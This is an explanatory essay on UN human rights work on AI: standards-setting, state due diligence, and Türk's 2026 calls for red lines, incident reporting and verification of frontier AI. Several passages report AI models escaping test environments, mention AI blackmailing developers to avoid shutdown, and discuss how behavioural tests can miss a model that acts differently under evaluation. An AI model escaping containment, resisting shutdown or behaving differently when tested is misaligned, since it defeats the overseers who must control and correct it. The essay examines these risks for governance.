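Companies also shape people's rights through technical standards, the agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together. Most standards are voluntary, but a company that ignores them may be unable to sell its product, and laws such as the EU AI Act give some legal weight. OHCHR's *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023) examined how the people who write standards affect everyone else.

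Its clearest example is the early web. The HTTP protocol sent pages unencrypted, so anyone who controlled part of the network could read or alter them, and OHCHR says this weakness contributed to mass surveillance programmes. Most web services have since moved to HTTPS, which encrypts traffic. Engineers made both choices, and each affected users' privacy. Police forces object that encryption makes crime harder to investigate, so even a standard that protects one right can have drawbacks elsewhere.

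The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity writes a standard for recording where an image or video came from and how people edited it. This record could help a voter check the video of the mayoral candidate. But a standard that made cameras record their owners' names could expose someone who had filmed police violence. OHCHR praised the coalition for assessing how people might misuse its standard, and recommended that other bodies do the same.

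Few of the people at risk take part in setting technical standards. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's main protocols, 38.9% of meeting participants came from the United States and 9.7% from China, according to data presented in 2021. The World Wide Web Consortium had nobody from Africa, Central America or South America on any of the bodies for which it published figures. Women made up about 15% of Task Force participants by one estimate, and 27% of participants in the study groups of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency.

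One reason is cost, since the ITU charged most companies 31,800 Swiss francs a year to join one of its sectors, and a single standard can take years of meetings. Much of the work is in English. The ITU also lets a state object to a civil society group's membership, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) accepts only one member body per country. These figures come from internet and telecommunications bodies, so they are only indirect evidence about the committees that write AI standards.

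OHCHR wanted standards bodies to screen proposals early for risks to human rights, assess the risky ones, and monitor a standard's effects after adopting it. It also wanted them to publish drafts, minutes and lists of participants, cut fees, pay travel costs, and ideally make the finished standards free. It said governments should include human rights experts in their delegations and refuse to support standards that would foreseeably enable abuses, and companies should carry out due diligence on the standards they propose.

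Some standards bodies reply that their work is technical, not political, and that human rights reviews would slow it down. The history of HTTP is a good answer to the first objection. The second is stronger, since every extra review takes time and expertise. Publishing standards for free would also cost ISO and its members revenue, because they sell them. OHCHR conceded that nobody can simply "hard-code" human rights into a standard.

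The office promised a follow-up project and later held a workshop with the Global Network Initiative on what companies could do. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of internet protocols, contributed to the study, according to the IETF's *UN report calls for new era for digital governance*. Ericsson had already done what OHCHR had in mind when it argued in a mobile standards group for protection against devices that secretly identify nearby phones.

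### What states owe across a system's life

In July 2023, two days after Türk's speech calling for regulation, the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 53/29 without a vote, giving his office (OHCHR) more of this work. The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023) says that some uses of AI present "an unacceptable risk to human rights" but does not name or ban them. It lists synthetic photorealistic images among the uses that can pose serious risks without safeguards. It also asks OHCHR to advise states on request, map the UN's existing work on the subject, and report on how technology companies apply the Guiding Principles.

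OHCHR presented its mapping report in July 2024, according to the Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024). In its 2025 report on technology companies, OHCHR drew attention to the often exploitative conditions of workers who prepare data for AI and asked states to require due diligence throughout a system's life, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre.

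A third report, A/HRC/62/33, deals with states' own duties. OHCHR published it on 18 June 2026, according to University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. In it, OHCHR asks governments to treat due diligence as continuous, from a system's design and training data to its use and any remedy, and to look for harms that build up across a group. If a welfare system flags people from one district slightly too often for five years, it has discriminated against them, though no single case file may reveal this.

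Much of the report concerns public purchasing, because governments often buy AI from private companies under rules that contain no binding human rights standards. A welfare ministry that followed the advice would proceed roughly like this:

1. Before signing, it commissions an independent human rights impact assessment, consults claimants and publishes the result.
2. It writes safeguards into the contract, so that the supplier cannot use trade secrecy to keep evidence from a court.
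3. It enters the system in a public register and monitors its errors in real use.
4. It lets claimants contest a decision and have a person review it.

A ministry should not use a system if it cannot effectively reduce a serious risk. OHCHR applies this precautionary principle to policing, borders, migration, welfare and the military, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. The EU AI Act, by contrast, exempts military uses. For higher-risk uses by companies, OHCHR wants regulators who can investigate and order independent audits, so companies would no longer be the only judges of their own products.

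The precautionary principle will be hardest to apply where OHCHR most wants it. A police force that wants a new tool will usually believe it can manage the risks, and only an oversight body with access to the evidence could overrule it. Peggy Hicks, a senior OHCHR official, said in Stanford HAI's *Where Generative AI Meets Human Rights* (2024) that the UN had called for a pause where abuses were most likely, but AI seemed to be advancing fastest in those areas, while governments wrote exceptions for national security and law enforcement. The 2026 report gives governments much more detailed advice, but they are still free to ignore it, as they were with the call for a pause.

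## The 2026 demand for international limits on advanced AI

Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are two of Türk's longest-standing concerns about AI, and he named both in his July 2023 speech. That November he urged the EU to strictly limit or prohibit remote biometric surveillance. By 2026 he had taken a firmer position on weapons. He told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that states should prohibit weapons that kill without human involvement, according to Global Issues' *AI* (2026). He also condemned Russia's reported use of autonomous drones, according to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026).

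Autonomous weapons mainly threaten the right to life. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote that states should not develop and use them unless they have established that doing so is compatible with that right. Accountability is also a problem, because if an autonomous drone mistakes a farmer for a soldier and kills him, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can blame one another. Türk objects to facial recognition on privacy grounds, but surveillance also affects freedom of assembly, since people may stay away from a protest if they expect the police to identify them.

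AI took up more of Türk's updates to the Council over time. In March 2024 he raised it as a source of election disinformation. A year later he complained that a few unelected "tech oligarchs" held data about people and knew how to manipulate them. In September 2026 he promised to make the relationship between AI and human agency "a priority for the years ahead", according to UNOG's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*.

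### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN had meanwhile acted on his 2023 suggestion of an international advisory body. Guterres appointed a 39-member body, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, but did not propose an agency with the power to inspect AI systems. Days later, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that took up both ideas. The Compact also calls on technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence, as OHCHR had long urged.

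In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 members summarise the evidence every year but do not prescribe policy. The United States was one of two countries that voted against their appointment in February 2026. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, where Türk compared AI with medicine.

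Neither body can make rules. IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* asked what would happen if companies refused to comply, and warned that people harmed by AI could rarely count on a remedy. The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI. Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a ban.

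### The speech of 7 September

Türk acknowledged the panel and the dialogue in his September speech but wanted far stronger action, according to Newsfirst's *Handful of Men Have Almost Unlimited Power Over AI*. He said he shared the fear of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". He called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety and security "before it is too late".

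At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that they would forbid outright. He also wanted independent verification and much closer cooperation on security within the industry. Including the supply chains makes sense because the Netherlands, for example, has the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But Taiwan, which manufactures most of those chips, is not a UN member, so an agreement would need some way to include it.

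According to Raja (2026), in *UN*, Türk said that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its test environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of test environments. Türk did not explain how AI might threaten humanity's survival. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* quoted a spokeswoman for his office, who said that failures of powerful systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. These would be grave harms, but a national power cut is very different from human extinction, and a red line meant to prevent one might do little to prevent the other.

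Türk also relied on the fears of AI insiders, whom he distrusts. In the same speech he said that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI and that the freedom they talked about was mostly freedom to exploit people's data. Insiders may exaggerate the power of their products, though admitting that a product could be dangerous also invites regulation. The incidents are better evidence than the insiders' fears.

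Several AI initiatives reached the Council at the same session, as countries competed to shape global rules, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

### The letter of 14 September

A week later Türk sent an open letter to states and frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose systems. He wrote that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", according to Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026). His demands depended on whom he was addressing. Most are taken from Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), and the examples in the last column are hypothetical.

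| Addressee | Demand | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | Act urgently to reduce risks | A developer delays a model until it can contain it |
| Host states | Require companies to report serious incidents | A developer tells a regulator within days that a model left its test environment |
| Host states | Verify what AI systems can do | Government experts test whether a model can attack a power grid |
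| Host states | Make human rights due diligence mandatory | A developer must study whom its model could harm and act on the findings |
| United States and China | Align their approaches | Neither country attracts developers by offering weaker rules |
| All states | Build consensus through multilateral institutions | Governments negotiate common limits at the UN |

The demands on host states are the most concrete, and some relevant laws already existed. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, generally within 15 days. Mandatory due diligence would also cover harms that build up without any single incident. According to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre, OHCHR had made this requirement central to its June report on states' obligations.

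Türk asked for the United States and China to align their AI rules because strict rules in only one country may drive companies to the other, or persuade the stricter country's government that it will lose the AI race. Each country then has a reason to relax its rules, even if both would prefer stricter ones. He wrote that no country can govern AI alone and that no company should "decide by itself which risks the world must accept".

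He also wrote that host states have "a particular obligation" to hold these companies to account. The Human Rights Committee similarly says that a state must ensure that business activity on its territory is consistent with the right to life of people abroad, where the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. The United States has long disputed that the Covenant protects people outside its territory.

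### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the development of powerful systems, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for continued progress with enough time for safeguards. He proposed third-party evaluation, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed.

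Türk welcomed the proposal, and industry self-regulation in general, but called voluntary measures "nowhere near sufficient", consistent with his position in 2023. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, and a company that keeps its promise may lose customers to one that does not. Many people in the industry see the problem too. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) reports that by July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help buy time to deal with emerging risks. The statement called for tools to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at once, Fortune (2026) reported.

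The executives were agreeing with Amodei, and none of this was a reply to Türk. Türk said in a November speech that he had written to the companies, but the AFP news agency's report of the speech mentions no reply from them.

The US government had already shown that a host state can restrain its companies. Fortune reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. The government therefore had much of the power Türk wanted it to use, but was not using it under public rules based on human rights.

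Some American groups wanted similar rules for different reasons. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They appealed to national security and the future of American communities, which may persuade more senators than a letter from the UN would.

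### The speech of 19 November

Türk returned to the subject at the RightsX summit in Geneva on 19 November. *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (Kitson, 2026) reports him saying that AI was "governed in an almost mediaeval way" by a select few with virtually no checks or accountability. He said that even a bottle of milk has to pass layers of tests and rules before it reaches a shop.

As evidence of a "democratic deficit", he said that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. AFP's report does not give his source or name the five. The companies that own the hardware don't always decide what to build with it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, rent much of their computing power from larger companies. Concentration may also make regulation easier, because there are fewer owners to inspect.

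The mediaeval comparison is fair for international rules, since states have not agreed on any binding limits on frontier AI. It is less fair for the EU, where the AI Act imposes duties on companies and fines for breaching them.

Türk also suggested giving AI the Universal Declaration of Human Rights "as the task" in training. Anthropic had already done something similar in 2023, when it drew on the Declaration for some of the principles it used to train its model Claude. The later escapes from test environments suggest that AI trained on good principles still needs outside checks.

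Türk responded to discussion of the chances that AI will bring about the collapse of civilisation by asking, "who decides what chances we take?"

### How much risk is acceptable

Human rights law helps with the question of who decides, because it supports public participation, reasons for decisions and independent courts. It gives much less guidance on how large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

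The closest precedents concern ordinary disasters. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the risk. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life by not doing what was necessary to protect the victims. States must therefore act on a serious danger that they know or ought to know about. But the court did not have to decide how likely a danger must be before a state has to act, and the danger of methane at a tip is much better understood than the danger of a future AI system.

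Safety regulators such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive do set limits on the probability of death. The Executive has used 1 in 10,000 as the highest annual chance of death that an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public. If a factory exposed 500 neighbours to that risk, one of them would die every 20 years on average. If an AI system had the same annual chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year, and if the disaster happened, nobody would survive to learn from it. A limit designed for factories is therefore far too lax for a danger to everyone.

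The proportionality test does not solve this either, because experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Remedies also cannot help after extinction. Both points are good reasons for prevention and support Türk's demands for evidence and outside scrutiny, but governments will have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

The two main host states, the United States and China, have also each ratified only one of the two Covenants that cover the rights Türk raised. The Global Issues report says that he named the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security. The United States has ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers life, privacy and personal security. China has ratified the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers food and health. Türk can still cite other law to both governments.

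### Whether red lines can be verified

In September 2025, before Türk called for red lines, more than 200 prominent figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on them, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). They wanted the limits in operation "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, CoinGeek reported. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any red lines.

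How well inspectors could check a red line depends on what it forbids. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would be among the easiest to verify, because large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors can count their chips. But computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less of it.

A ban on a behaviour, such as escaping from a test environment, is harder to verify because tests can prove that a model has broken the ban but not that it never will. If evaluators run 3,000 tests and the model never tries to escape, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95% confident only that it tries in fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, those test results would still be consistent with nearly 1,000 escape attempts a day. The calculation also assumes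 that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

Limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, because a drone that needs a pilot's permission to fire may be physically identical to one that does not, and soldiers could switch between the two with a software update. Fortune reports that some experts want an agreement like nuclear arms control. AI would be harder to inspect, because nuclear inspectors track material that is difficult to produce, whereas anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them.

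Verification can therefore support some red lines much better than others, and Türk would strengthen his case by saying which ones he wants. Whichever he chooses, independent evaluators would need access to the companies. In September, the AI Evaluator Forum published a statement with more than 200 signatures that set out minimum conditions for placing evaluators inside companies. Another statement, with 141 signatures, called for shared standards so that results can be compared between countries. Pielemeier compared these two with the employees' statement and a letter on human rights that his own organisation helped to coordinate. He found that all four supported independent oversight but had few signatories in common.

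### The call for a moratorium

Some campaigners thought regulation alone was too slow. On 29 September, civil society groups called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI, in a statement reprinted in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). More than 60 organisations and experts backed it, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They wanted governments to halt the development, financing and sale of these models, companies to stop work on them, and investors to withhold funding.

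Their conditions for lifting the moratorium, which overlap with Türk's demands, include independent certification before release, disclosure of serious incidents, and mandatory due diligence backed by civil and criminal liability. Governments would also have to restrict the use of AI in critical sectors and prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as an AI system's ability to improve itself faster than people can contain it.

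The two positions differ mainly on whether companies should keep developing AI while governments write the rules. Türk welcomed a plan under which companies would continue more cautiously. The campaigners want development to stop first, which is closer to Bachelet's position in 2021 and to Türk's own comparison with medicines.

A moratorium would protect people during the negotiations and give companies a strong reason to help finish them. But it would delay useful products, and it could cover a great many systems, because the statement defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm". Above all, the United States and China would each have to trust that the other had stopped, so much of the verification Türk is asking for would have to be in place sooner.

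### Present harms

Other critics have worried that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Amnesty International noted in *Global companies must act now to ensure responsible artificial intelligence* (2023) that some of the people warning about the end of civilisation ran the companies responsible for the technology. It urged them to carry out due diligence straight away. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, campaigners at the UK's AI Safety Summit that November also wanted governments to prioritise well-established harms, such as those in welfare, at work and at borders.

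By 2026 many campaigners were combining the two concerns. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) called for strict regulation to hold companies accountable for past harm and prevent future harm. The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Mary Robinson, one of Türk's predecessors, wanted "AI safety" to cover social, political and economic effects. Türk takes much the same view. In his letter he defined AI safety as the active protection of people, communities, institutions and future generations, and in November he warned about both biased algorithms and attacks on infrastructure.

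The objection still has some force, because regulators have limited money and staff. A government that spends its whole AI budget on testing frontier models will do nothing for an applicant wrongly rejected by the retail chain's hiring chatbot. Of the three main duties Türk wants host states to impose or carry out, mandatory due diligence is the most likely to help her.
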